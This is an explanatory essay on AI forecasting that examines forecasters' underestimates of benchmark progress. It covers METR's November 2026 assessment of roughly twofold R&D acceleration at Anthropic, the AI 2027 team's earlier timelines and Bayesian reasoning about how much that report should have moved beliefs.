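Forecasters were too low on 12 of the 15 results from the contest, the tournament and the survey. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, the chance of 12 or more falling above it would be about 1.8%, which looks like strong evidence of a bias.

The results are not independent, though. If all the results in each set rise and fall together, there are only three independent outcomes, and the chance of all three going the way these did is one in eight. Even these three are not fully independent, because the contest and the tournament both asked about MATH and MMLU.

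Many of the recent misses also share a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A forecaster who did not foresee reasoning models would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, coding and computer use.

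The choice of benchmarks biases the count in the same direction, because researchers build benchmarks that current models fail. Scores start near zero, and the record can only rise. People also tend to retell the dramatic cases. The 2021 contest's underestimate of MATH scores is famous, but few people recall that the Metaculus crowd later overestimated MATH scores in 2023 and expected too much progress toward general AI by 2025.

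The record supports raising forecasts of benchmark scores modestly, and raising them more if they rely on a trend from before 2024. It does not support raising every AI forecast, since predictions about computing power, publications and the length of real tasks have often been too high.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change in forecasters' beliefs in late 2026 followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers.

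METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

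That figure depends on how analysts calculate it. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

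METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would then have raised it to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can examine the index but not much of what persuaded METR.

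### News, or a correction that was overdue?

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the *AI 2027* team's forecasts sharply earlier. The team now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They called METR's report the biggest single reason for the change.

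The report was a large surprise under their own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, a surprisal of over 4.6 bits. Measured by this speedup, the companies were five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the same authors had recently judged overall progress to be behind it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that people should already have expected much of the news. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists earlier signals. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before, and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 came from the same index with newer, unreleased models added. In a later post, Mowshowitz described many of the changes as people "fixing their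 failure to update previously", and asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

His question applies conservation of expected evidence, which implies that anyone who expected an alarming report should have become more alarmed before it came out. Others had drawn strong conclusions even earlier. Anthropic had said that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated in July that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Higher output per researcher does not translate directly into faster progress, since experiments also need computing power.

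Careful people had good reasons for not moving further. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to lead, so many readers discounted its figures. Its public risk report in August stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The public could not have known that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a larger one plausible, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports. Nor could it have known that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, as METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found.

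A simple calculation shows how both readings can be partly right. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI companies are improving their models twice as fast as before, and that Anthropic's published figures are four times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The probability should rise to 31%. If METR's report is then also five times as likely if the speedup is real, the probability should rise to 69%. A reader who ignored the company's figures until METR confirmed them would jump from 10% to 69% in one day, while one who had taken them into account would move from 31% to 69%. METR's report was informative for both, and the extra 21 points in the first reader's jump are the overdue correction that Mowshowitz describes.

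This also affects the 4.6-bit figure, because the August forecast came before the documentation for Opus 5.5 and so is the wrong baseline for the surprise on 5 November. The forecasters published no forecast from the day before, when their probability should have been higher.

Some evidence suggests people have now moved too far toward expecting fast progress. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz himself worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

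The disagreement changes what counts as a surprise at the next launch. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year before the acceleration, and Anthropic releases a model that scores 11 points higher than the one it released six months earlier.

| Assumed pace | Expected gain (points) | Surprise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 7.5 | +3.5 |
| 1.4 times the old rate | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.9 times the old rate | 14.3 | −3.3 |

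A forecaster who had not corrected for the acceleration would see fast progress, while one who had adopted METR's central figure would be disappointed.
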